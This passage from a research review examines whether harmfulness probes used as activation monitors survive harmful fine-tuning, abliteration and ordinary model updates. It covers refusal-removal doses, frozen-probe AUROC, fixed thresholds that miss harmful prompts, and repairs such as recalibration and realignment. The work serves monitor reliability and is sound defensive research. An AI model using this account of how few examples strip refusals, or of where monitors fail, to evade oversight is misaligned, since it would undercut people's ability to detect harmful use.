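where u is a direction perpendicular to w. At 42° the two coefficients are 0.74 and 0.67, and at 73° they are 0.29 and 0.96. The ranking survives if prompts hardly vary along u, or if harmful prompts tend to score higher along u too. It suffers if prompts vary along u for reasons unrelated to harm, and the larger the angle, the more that variation counts.

### Two ways to extract a direction

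Even within one unmodified model, the recovered direction depends on how the researcher reads the activations. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods on the four instruction-tuned models, using the chat template for both. One pooled the activations over the tokens of the prompt, as in the main experiments. The other used only the last token of the whole prompt, which is how Arditi and colleagues obtain candidates for the refusal direction. At the same layer, the two directions were 73° apart on average, ranging from 63° to 78°. (The match with Gemma-3's 73° rotation is a coincidence.)

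Both directions detect harmfulness well. The pooled direction had a mean AUROC of about 0.99 on pooled activations, as did the last-token direction on last-token activations. When the activations were swapped, the pooled direction averaged 0.983 and the last-token direction averaged 0.940.

To test whether the two methods detected the same thing, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes. On last-token activations, AUROC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.60 and 0.80. The procedure itself causes some of this drop, because removing the mean-difference direction leaves the two classes of training prompts with the same average. The result for pooled activations is more informative. AUROC there changed by at most 0.020, so those probes did not rely mainly on the last-token direction.

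This may be partly because pooling takes each coordinate's maximum separately, so the resulting vector can combine values from many tokens and need not match the model's state at any of them. The words of the request also contribute directly to a pooled vector, but they affect the last token's vector only through attention. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe identifies a direction specific to the extraction method, and that these measurements cannot show whether the two directions reflect one underlying feature or two.

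The comparison between instruction-tuned and abliterated models used pooled activations of plain text. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from such activations in the instruction-tuned models, the difference between the class averages kept at least 99% of its length. If abliteration removed a similar direction from the published models, it removed something the pooled probes barely relied on, so it is not very surprising that the probes still worked. A harder test would be to retrain probes at the last token of abliterated models, using the chat template. Tian and colleagues did probe the final prompt token, but in models whose refusals had been removed by fine-tuning.

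### What a retrained probe cannot establish

Probes already separate the prompts well in base models, which have had no safety training, so a high AUROC after fine-tuning does not show that anything from safety training has survived. Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 in three base models, against 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models built from them. In Llorente-Saguer's study, optimised probes on the four base models reached 0.970 to 0.987. Even if fine-tuning erased everything that safety training had added to a model's representation of harm, a retrained probe might lose only a few hundredths of AUROC.

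A retrained probe also does not show that the fine-tuned model uses the harmfulness information. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) distinguishes how decodable harmfulness is from how much an activation supports refusal. It finds that harmfulness is already decodable in base models, but that instruction-tuned models write refusal into the residual stream more strongly and more specifically for harmful prompts. Showing that the fine-tuned model uses the information would take steering experiments on that model, like those of Zhao and colleagues.

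The result is also of limited help to someone who already runs a monitor, because retraining requires access to the altered model's activations, labelled prompts and the knowledge that the model has changed. Without retraining, the monitor keeps using its old direction, which can perform poorly even when a new probe scores well. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3, a newly fitted direction had an AUROC of 0.979, while the base model's direction missed more than four-fifths of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

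## Frozen probes after harmful fine-tuning, by dose and model family

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of frozen probes after harmful fine-tuning. They trained probes on six chat models, then fine-tuned the models on up to 100 harmful examples to remove their refusals. The frozen probes still ranked most of the harmful prompts above most of the benign ones, even though the models refused almost nothing.

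### The models, the attack and the probes

The six checkpoints come from four pretrained families. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-DPO share a base model, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B are two sizes of one family, and Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B are each the only checkpoint from their family. A seventh model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was unsuitable because it refused only 16–18% of harmful requests before any attack.

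Lee and colleagues applied LoRA to the attention matrices and trained on a dose of 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each run made three passes over the examples in batches of four, or 75 weight updates at a dose of 100 and about six at a dose of 5. They attacked each checkpoint three times at every dose, each time with different training examples and starting values for the LoRA matrices.

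The probes were logistic and read the last token of the prompt at 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% of the network's depth. In a 32-layer model these are layers 9, 14, 19 and 24. Each probe was trained on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts.

All 400 prompts also came from PKU-SafeRLHF. A prompt counted as harmful if its responses in the dataset had been flagged as unsafe above a minimum severity, and as benign if all its responses were safe. A risky request that received only safe responses would therefore be mislabeled as benign. But taking both classes from one source makes the test harder than the usual contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca, whose prompts a classifier can separate almost perfectly from the words alone.

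### How many examples each model withstands

The table shows how often the models refused AdvBench requests before and after the attack, and how often the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled the attacked models' answers unsafe. Ranges cover the three runs. The last two columns count the runs in which the model refused at most 20% of harmful requests after a small dose.

| Checkpoint | Refusals before | Refusals at dose 100 | Unsafe answers at dose 100 | Successful attacks at dose 5 | Successful attacks at dose 10 |
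|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92–96% | 0% | 94–98% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91–93% | 0% | 87–96% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 89–95% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97–99% | 0–1% | 92–98% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99–100% | 1–6% | 89–94% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Every attack with a dose of 25 or more examples succeeded on every checkpoint. Five examples were enough for Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, but ten were not enough for Tulu-3-8B or OLMo-2-7B in any of the three runs.

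Llama and Tulu started from the same pretrained weights, so their different resistance must come from the training that turned each into a chat model. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the larger OLMo-2 model gave way at a lower dose than the smaller one.

The exact dose needed to remove a model's refusals is less certain. In a separate round of training, Lee and colleagues could not remove OLMo-2-13B's refusals with five or ten examples, although all three attacks with ten had succeeded in the main experiment. A larger dose also meant more weight updates, because the number of passes over the data was fixed. A model that still refused after training on ten examples might therefore have stopped refusing with more passes over the same ten.

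Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10% even when five of the 100 training examples were harmful and the other 95 were benign.

### The ranking after the attack

On Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen probes had an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.997 over 24 measurements, taken at four depths in each of six attacked models. Three of these models were attacked at a dose of 100, and one each at doses of 5, 10 and 25. Across all six checkpoints at a dose of 100, the AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 over 72 measurements.

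Results as weak as 0.750 were uncommon. In 67 of the 72 measurements, the frozen probe did better than a classifier that used only the words of the prompts and scored at most 0.846. None of the five exceptions came from Llama-3.1-8B, where no measurement fell below 0.892.

The 72 measurements come from 18 attacked models, each measured at four depths, and the three models made from the same checkpoint share the same original probes and prompts, so the measurements are not independent. For general claims about model families, the effective sample is the four families.

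These results also help address a problem in Tian and colleagues' study, where the retrained probes could have been detecting refusals of benign prompts. Lee and colleagues measured refusals in 12 attacked models made from three of their checkpoints. On average, the models refused 1% of AdvBench requests and none of the safe prompts in XSTest. Because these models refuse so rarely, a probe cannot separate harmful from benign prompts by predicting refusals. It could still be detecting an internal refusal signal that no longer affects the answer, a possibility that Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning result also leaves open.

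### Prompts that the probe has not seen

The main AUROC figures are inflated because Lee and colleagues scored the frozen probes on the same 400 prompts used to train them, although on a different model.

To see why this matters, let x be a prompt's activation in the original model and x + δ its activation after the attack. The frozen probe's new score is

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ.

The part in brackets is the prompt's old score, which training had already fitted for these 400 prompts, and only the second part, w·δ, is new.

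If an attack changed nothing, δ would be zero. The frozen probe would then rank its 400 training prompts almost perfectly, but it would do only as well on new prompts as it had on the original model. On the original Llama-3.1-8B, probes tested on prompts left out of their training had AUROCs of 0.958 to 0.973 in cross-validation. Some frozen probes scored as high as 0.997 on the attacked models. The attack hardly improved the probe, so the higher scores are probably due to reusing the training prompts.

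Lee and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B. They removed every prompt that might have appeared in the attack's training data, then trained new probes on the original model with 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. They froze these probes and tested them on the attacked models with another 200 prompts of each kind. Across four depths and three attacked models, AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942.

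All 12 of these measurements are below the original model's cross-validated range, so harmful fine-tuning seems to damage the ranking. Much of this loss is not visible in the main figures. Its size is difficult to estimate because the new prompts may be slightly harder. The word-based classifier scored 0.813 on them, compared with 0.834 to 0.846 on the earlier set. That difference is too small to explain the worst results, which are more than 0.13 below the original model's range.

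The stricter test covers only Llama-3.1-8B, which did comparatively well in the main experiment. If reusing prompts raised the other checkpoints' scores by a similar amount, the weakest of them would score well below 0.750 on new prompts. The stricter test's prompts also came from the corpus that supplied the attack's training examples, so it does not measure how well a frozen probe would rank other kinds of harmful requests.

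### Does the probe get worse with dose?

The published figures are not enough to establish whether AUROC falls steadily as the dose rises. Lee and colleagues give one range for all the Llama measurements, and they ran only one attack at each of the three smaller doses in that comparison. Differences between individual runs could easily hide a trend or create a false one.

The range limits how large a decline could be. Llama-3.1-8B had lost nearly all its refusals at a dose of 5 examples, but the frozen probe's AUROC on the original prompts stayed at or above 0.892 at doses up to 100. Refusals and the probe's ranking of prompts respond very differently to dose. Few refusals remain after five examples, but further examples can still change the activations.

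For the other five checkpoints, the frozen-probe results cover only a dose of 100. We therefore cannot tell whether the probe also stays more accurate at a dose of ten on models that resist ten harmful examples, such as Tulu-3-8B. Behaviour may not predict probe accuracy, because a small update could shift a model's activations considerably before it changes many answers, or change the answers through a few late layers and barely affect the probe.

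### Differences between families

The AUROC figures are also pooled across checkpoints, so they do not show which family produced the 0.750. Accuracy figures for four of the checkpoints allow a partial comparison between families. For each attacked model, Lee and colleagues found the threshold at which the frozen probe classified the most prompts correctly. A deployed monitor could not do this because it requires the correct labels, but the resulting accuracy measures how well the probe's scores separate the classes even when the original threshold has failed.

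On 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, flagging every prompt would give 67% accuracy. With the best threshold, probe accuracy was 94–97% at one depth and 88–90% at another in Llama-3.1-8B, and 89–94% at one depth and 77–86% at another in Qwen2.5-14B. The probes' ranking of prompts seems to have degraded more in Qwen, but accuracy differed about as much between depths within each model as it did between the two models. A low score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that frozen probes work poorly across a whole model family.

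A family's resistance to the attack also does not consistently match the accuracy of its probe. Llama-3.1-8B lost its refusals after five examples, yet its frozen probe ranked prompts well. Qwen2.5-14B kept its refusals after five examples in every run, but its probe did worse in some of these measurements. With so few models, this is only a reason not to use resistance as a stand-in for probe accuracy.

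### Two attacks with similar effects on behaviour

An earlier experiment suggests that the content of the training data matters as well as the dose. *No Two Devils Alike* compares two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each using ten examples and five passes over them. One trained the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The other, called identity shifting, taught the model that it was an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and to introduce itself as one before answering.

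Both attacks raised the average harmfulness score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of the answers received the worst score.

The frozen probes used the difference between the original model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, taken at the last token. The means came from half of a set of 110 harmful and 110 harmless prompts, and the other half was the test set. A second test combined 100 requests from JailbreakBench with harmless instructions from a different source. These results therefore come from prompts the probes had not seen, unlike Lee and colleagues' main figures.

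After identity shifting, the frozen probe did almost as well at every layer as it had on the original model. After training on harmful examples, it still worked in the middle layers but became much less accurate in the upper ones. A monitor can therefore work much better on one model than on another that is about equally willing to give harmful answers.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples also shifted the activations of harmful prompts much further than those of harmless prompts, while identity shifting moved both by about the same distance. In the equation above, AUROC can fall if w·δ lowers the scores of harmful prompts more than those of harmless prompts, but not if w·δ is the same for every prompt.

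The study concludes that identity shifting moves activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction, w. The distances alone do not establish this, because two groups can move equally far in different directions, or move together along w. The stable probe results show only that the movement barely changed the ranking.

This experiment covers only one older model. Its harmless prompts are ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful ones in topic and wording, so the two sets are easier to tell apart than two sets of prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Still, the result for harmful examples agrees with Lee and colleagues' stricter test that a frozen probe can remain useful after such an attack, even though the attack affects it.

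### Larger attacks and reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues also attacked Llama-3.1-8B by training nearly all its weights on 100 harmful examples, which again reduced refusals to zero. But their frozen-probe results come from the LoRA attacks, so they do not show whether the ranking holds after full-parameter training.

The nearest evidence comes from *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026), which trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 64 harmful prompts and compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning attack, the model wrote its own answers, and a second model gave higher rewards to answers that violated a safety policy more seriously. Both methods produced models with nearly the maximum harmfulness score.

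Kabir and Tiganj measured the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations along the original model's refusal direction, which they had computed from the difference between such averages. They did not test a harmfulness probe, but this gap resembles the one between the average scores of a frozen mean-difference probe. In both models, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the gap than supervised fine-tuning did. That is encouraging for frozen probes, but their AUROC also depends on how widely the individual scores scatter.

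The models' explicit judgements followed the same pattern. When asked whether harmful requests violated a safety policy, the models trained by reinforcement learning gave ratings close to those of the original models, but the ratings from models trained by supervised fine-tuning collapsed.

The supervised runs used a learning rate 100 times higher than the reinforcement learning runs, so reinforcement learning may not be inherently less damaging. Llama's score on grade-school maths problems fell from 76.9% to 2.4% after supervised training, but was 77.5% after reinforcement learning. Much of the lost separation could be part of this general damage to the model. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the settings were not matched, and they did not repeat the training with different seeds.

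Another of their tests shows a clear difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in Qwen but not in Llama. They told the attacked models to consider whether a request was safe before answering it. In Qwen, this instruction cut the average harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 after reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 after supervised fine-tuning. In Llama, the score fell to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and 2.5 after supervised fine-tuning, so the supervised model responded at least as strongly to the instruction.

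Other studies tested frozen probes after heavier training, but that training did not aim to remove refusals. Tsatsos tested distilled and instruction-tuned successors of base models, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested routine updates. No published study appears to report the AUROC of a frozen harmfulness probe after harmful fine-tuning on thousands of examples or after harmful reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues used at most 100 examples from one harmful corpus, used only supervised training, and tested models of at most 14 billion parameters.

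Their result may not extend to stronger attacks. Using the same 100 examples, Lee and colleagues applied LoRA to more of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices and trained for eight passes instead of one, which more than tripled the average size of the weight change. Tian and colleagues' attack, which used eight times as many updates as the main attack here, rotated the harmfulness direction in Llama-3.1-8B by 69°. After such a rotation, a frozen probe would have to rely on whatever separation remained along its old direction.

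## Why a fixed threshold fails when the ranking survives

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and its operator chooses that threshold using the original model's scores. Harmful fine-tuning can shift the scores enough that the monitor misses most harmful prompts at that threshold, even when the order of the scores is almost unchanged.

### Shifted scores and shrinking gaps

When fine-tuning moves a prompt's activation by δ, the frozen probe's score changes by w·δ. Let m₀ and m₁ be the average scores of harmless and harmful prompts on the original model, and let c₀ and c₁ be the averages of w·δ over the same two classes. After fine-tuning, the gap between the class averages is

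(m₁ − m₀) + (c₁ − c₀).

Suppose w·δ has the same value c for every prompt. AUROC then stays the same, but a monitor with threshold T flags a prompt only if its original score was above T − c. When c is negative, this has the same effect as raising the threshold by |c| on the original model.

If harmful scores fall further than harmless ones, the gap between the two classes shrinks. Unless the scores also become less scattered, the classes then overlap more, which lowers both AUROC and accuracy. Moving the threshold does not reduce the overlap.

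Exact formulas are available when the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ:

AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀)/(σ√2))

detection rate = Φ((m₁ − T)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and the detection rate is another name for the true-positive rate. AUROC depends on the gap between the classes, while the detection rate depends on how far the harmful scores lie above the threshold.

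For example, suppose σ is 1, harmless prompts score −2 on average, harmful ones score +2, and the threshold is 0. The last column of the table shows the detection rate after the threshold is reset to the 95th percentile of the harmless scores, which allows 5% false alarms.

| Change to the scores | AUROC | Detection at threshold 0 | False alarms at threshold 0 | Detection after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
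| None | 0.998 | 98% | 2% | 99% |
| Every score falls by 3 | 0.998 | 16% | about 0% | 99% |
| Every score rises by 3 | 0.998 | about 100% | 84% | 99% |
| Averages move to −1 and +1 | 0.921 | 84% | 16% | 64% |

When every score falls by 3, the monitor goes from catching nearly all harmful prompts to catching about one in six. Resetting the threshold to about −3.4 restores detection to 99%. When the gap between harmful and harmless scores halves, 0 is still the most accurate threshold, and moving it can only trade missed harmful prompts against false alarms.

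Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, demonstrated both effects on simulated data. A large shift of every score left AUROC at 0.804 but cut accuracy at the fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Weakening the signal to 0.3 of its strength cut accuracy similarly, to 57.9%, but also lowered AUROC to 0.670. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal.

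Varshney recommends regressing each prompt's new score on its old one to distinguish a shift in scores from a weakened signal. A pure shift gives a slope of 1, while weakening the signal in the simulation lowered the slope to 0.69 or 0.45. This check needs the same prompts scored on both models, but no labels. The simulation cannot show how often either problem occurs in real models.

### Missed harm after harmful fine-tuning

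Lee and colleagues found that the fixed threshold often failed after an attack with 100 harmful examples. In the 72 measurements where the frozen probes had AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995, accuracy at the original threshold ranged from 50% to 95% and was at most 60% in 49 of them. Half the prompts were harmful, so a monitor that flagged every prompt, or none, would have scored 50%.

They also measured how far the scores had moved. For each measurement, they divided the size of the change in the same prompts' average score after the attack by the standard deviation of the original scores. Accuracy had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.80 with this movement, so the threshold generally did worse where the scores had moved further. A shift common to all prompts would produce this pattern, but the average can also change when only one class moves, so the correlation does not distinguish a common shift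 from a shrinking gap between the classes.

On the set of 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, a monitor that flagged nothing would be 33% accurate. At one depth in Tulu-3-8B, the fixed threshold scored 33% in all three attacked models. It scored 34% at one depth in OLMo-2-7B and 35–39% at one depth in Llama-3.1-8B. These monitors had almost stopped flagging prompts, so nearly all their errors were missed harmful prompts. They would have raised hardly any false alarms, and an operator who tracked only false alarms would have seen an improvement.

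### False alarms after public model updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that ordinary updates more often caused the opposite error. They tested 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. The first set has seven updates, each from a base model, and six of them lead to its instruction-tuned version. The later set has four new releases of instruction-tuned models and five single stages of post-training. Shire and Kim tested two updates from the first set on two datasets, which brings the total to 18 cases.

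For each case, Shire and Kim trained logistic probes on the older model's activations, averaged over the prompt's tokens. They set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the newer model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven.

The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when an instruction-tuned version replaced the base model Mistral-7B v0.1. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, which was its largest change in any case. At a middle layer of the same pair, the probe flagged 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts before the replacement and 48.0% after.

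The table shows some of the cases. Shire and Kim averaged each ratio over 1,000 random choices of the prompts that set the threshold, so the first ratio is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Detection, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
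| Llama-3-8B base to Llama-3.1-8B base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

Detection rose in all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled, as one would expect if harmful and benign scores had risen together. In the last row of the table, scores fell and the monitor's detection rate halved. AUROC fell by less than 0.006 in both Mistral updates, so an operator could not have told from AUROC whether to expect more false alarms or more missed detections.

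A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate is sensitive to shifts in the benign scores because it lies far out in their tail. If those scores are normally distributed, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, and an upward shift of one standard deviation raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 9%. The same shift raises a 5% rate to 26%, which is a smaller relative increase. Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate doubled in ten of 18 cases with the 1% threshold and in five with the 5% threshold.

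The spread of the scores matters too. Shire and Kim compared the real change in false alarms with a model that rescales each old benign score f to

μ₁ + (f − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values afterwards. Across 63 measurements at several layers of the nine later updates, the model came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change 90.5% of the time. Using only the shift in the average, it did so 73.0% of the time. In the 22 measurements where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the figures were 77% and 41%. A pure shift is therefore too simple an account of these updates, although the two numbers μ₁ and σ₁ explain most of the change.

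The problem also occurs with nonlinear probes. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, false alarms at least doubled in seven of the nine cases they tested, compared with eight for the linear probe.

### Why the direction of the error differs

What the models were trained to do may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Lee and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests, while instruction tuning usually includes training to refuse them. Compliance training might lower a probe's scores, so that a fixed threshold misses harmful requests, while safety training might raise them and cause false alarms.

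Shire and Kim's fine-tunes give this idea some support. They used LoRA to fine-tune the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 either on Alpaca or, for safety, on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset from which Lee and colleagues took their harmful answers. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times with Alpaca. At a layer near the middle, the safety data raised detection by 27 percentage points and Alpaca by 4.

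Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but they do not claim to have demonstrated the cause. They trained only one model, with a single run for each dataset and training length. The error was greatest after 25 steps, rather than after 100 or 400, so it did not grow steadily with more training.

Token position is another possible explanation. Lee and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. When Shire and Kim read the last token in their nine later updates, false alarms no longer doubled in any of them. They fell by more than half in the Mistral update and in two updates between instruction-tuned models, Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 and Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. But Shire and Kim also changed the layer and the strength of the probe's regularisation (the penalty on large weights), so position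 may not be the only cause.

The input format also complicates the comparison. The nine cases in the first set used plain text for both versions, and false alarms at least doubled in eight of them. In the later set, false alarms doubled in two of nine cases, but most of those models received input in their chat templates. The format, rather than the kind of update, may explain why fewer cases failed in the later set. An operator cannot safely predict from the type of training alone which way the scores will shift, and has to measure them on the new model.

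### Checking the threshold without new labels

Benign prompts kept from before the update are enough for a basic check. The operator runs them through the new model and counts how many the old threshold flags. Shire and Kim also tried estimating the false-positive rate from the average and standard deviation of these prompts' scores, on the assumption that the scores are normal. The estimated change is

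[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

This estimate was tested on 156 measurements across many layers of the models in the first nine cases. A measurement counted as a failure if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The estimate raised an alarm for 91.8% of the failures and no alarm for 89.8% of the other measurements. Direct counting did about as well, at 93.6% and 88.6%. A rule that raised an alarm if AUROC fell by 0.05 or more or ended below 0.70 caught 1.9% of the failures.

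The average score is particularly useful when scores fall, as they did after harmful fine-tuning. A 1% threshold initially flags only about ten of 1,000 benign prompts. After that count reaches zero, it can't reflect further drops, but the average still shows how far scores have fallen.

### Resetting the threshold

Recalibration keeps the probe's weights but sets a new threshold from the scores of benign prompts on the changed model. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 100 benign scores, then tested it on 200 harmful prompts and 100 other benign prompts. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy after recalibration was 96–97% at the shallowest depth but only 63–70% at the deepest.

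Resetting the threshold made some results worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy improved in eight of 12 measurements and fell in four. It also fell in Qwen2.5-14B at layer 28, where the recalibrated monitors scored between 45% and 73%. If about 95 of the 100 benign prompts passed, an accuracy of 45% means that the monitor caught only around a fifth of the harmful ones. The most accurate threshold would have done much better, because limiting false alarms to 5% is a different goal from maximizing accuracy and can lower accuracy a lot in a set with twice as many harmful prompts as benign ones.

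These tests reused the prompts that had trained the probe. On new prompts, which were tested only on Llama-3.1-8B, recalibration raised the mean balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and benign prompts) from 0.602 to 0.713. The 95% confidence interval for this gain was 0.091 to 0.130, although the interval for the shallowest layer included zero. The false-positive rate was between 4% and 9%, against a target of 5%. Some deviation from the target is unavoidable because about five of the 100 calibration prompts determine the threshold.

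A balanced accuracy of 0.713 with false alarms in that range implies that the recalibrated monitors caught about half of the harmful prompts on average. The remaining errors probably come from the ranking, where harmful and harmless prompts have overlapping scores that a better threshold cannot separate. AUROC on these prompts was 0.824 to 0.942, and under the normal formulas above, an AUROC of 0.88 allows a detection rate of about 51% at 5% false alarms.

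Recalibrating a probe that does not need it can make it less accurate. As a control, Lee and colleagues reset the probe's threshold for a model fine-tuned on benign data, and balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points at all four depths. Checking the scores first is therefore better than resetting the threshold after every update.

Shire and Kim had more prompts and a smaller loss of ranking. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 benign prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases, but it did not always restore detection. After the largest update, from Mistral's base model to its instruct version, the reset monitor caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. With the old threshold, the monitor had caught 79.1% after the update, but only because it flagged far more prompts of both kinds. The loss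 of ranking was also somewhat larger at the high end of the scores, where a 1% threshold operates, than the small fall in AUROC suggested.

The benign prompts need to resemble the ones on which the operator wants to control false alarms. Unfiltered traffic is easier to collect, and a method called quantile transfer uses it to set the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, this method kept the false-positive rate between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target.

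Quantile transfer fails if harmful requests become more common. A monitor that flags 1% of benign prompts and 40% of harmful ones flags about 1.4% of traffic when 1% of traffic is harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the monitor still flags 1.4% of traffic, it can catch at most 28% of harmful prompts. When Shire and Kim tested this change, detection fell to 20.5–22.9% in the seven cases from one dataset and to about 32% in the two cases from the other.

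### Correcting the activations

Other repairs change the input to the probe and keep its weights and threshold. Shire and Kim's probes standardise each activation coordinate, subtracting its average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. After an update, one can recompute both statistics on the new model. Doing so with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target.

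When most traffic was harmless, however, the same repair produced 5 to 24 times as many false alarms as intended. In the worked example, the average score over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts is 0, but the average over harmless prompts alone is −2. Treating the harmless average as the new zero raises every score by 2, which pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold and causes the extra false alarms.

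Realignment tries to undo the movement of the activations themselves. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation x′ close to the old activation x. The frozen probe then scores

w·(Ax′) + b.

Duan tested this on 216 combinations of model, update, probe and layer. The update had made the probe stale in 111 of them, and realignment repaired all 111. Half of the 54 combinations with harmfulness probes needed repair, and their AUROC returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 on the original models. Fitting the map on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so an arbitrary linear map would not have produced these gains. Retraining the probe, which needs labels, also worked well, recovering a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC in a separate check.

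Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. None of the 111 cases needed a further step to calibrate the scores under this criterion. But moving a threshold cannot change AUROC, so the criterion could not have shown whether the threshold needed to move.

Shire and Kim checked the false-positive rate after realignment, fitting the map in two ways. Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalises large coefficients, while the Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. They applied each to three sets of nine cases: the two sets of public updates and their own LoRA fine-tunes. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With Procrustes, it missed by that much in six, four and three of the nine cases in the respective sets.

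AUROC was acceptable by Duan's criteria before realignment and remained so throughout, so Shire and Kim did not test how well their maps repair a damaged ranking. Duan does not specify how to fit the map, so their versions may also differ from the original. Still, a good AUROC after realignment does not guarantee that the old threshold works. One likely reason is that these methods minimise average error over all activations, while the false-positive rate depends on the few highest-scoring benign prompts. An operator can realign the activations and then reset the threshold on the mapped scores, but needs to check the false-positive rate either way.

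Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map by giving the probe a different kind of input. They choose several hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angles between its activation g and the anchors' activations g₁, …, gₖ:

rⱼ = arccos(g·gⱼ / (|g||gⱼ|)).

Each g combines the residual stream from every layer. After an update, the operator only has to run the unlabelled anchors through the new model. The operator can then apply the same probe to the new angles, even if the new model has a different number of layers or coordinates. Bakker and Louizos report that these probes retain more of their performance after model updates than standard probes do.

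If an update applies the same rotation to all the activations, the angles between them do not change. Adding the same vector to every activation generally does change the angles, and such a shift is one way a fixed threshold fails. Bakker and Louizos judge their probes mainly by AUROC, so their results do not show whether a threshold set on one model would give the same false-positive rate on the next.

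## Where in the network the signal survives and refusal is lost

Harmful fine-tuning reduces a frozen probe's accuracy more at some layers than at others. The layers where the probe still works may not be the ones that determine whether the model refuses. To find where refusal is lost, researchers copy internal states from the original model into the fine-tuned one and check which of them restore refusals. Neither measurement shows which weights fine-tuning changed most.

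### Frozen probes at different depths

The table shows the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' frozen probes at each depth after recalibration, measured on the 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Each range covers three models attacked at a dose of 100.

| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | OLMo-2-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (layer 9, or 14 in Qwen) | 81–89% | 96–97% | 84–94% |
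| 45% (layer 14, or 21 in Qwen) | 79–87% | 88–91% | 81–92% |
| 60% (layer 19, or 28 in Qwen) | 69–77% | 72–75% | 45–73% |
| 75% (layer 24, or 36 in Qwen) | 72–74% | 63–70% | 76–83% |

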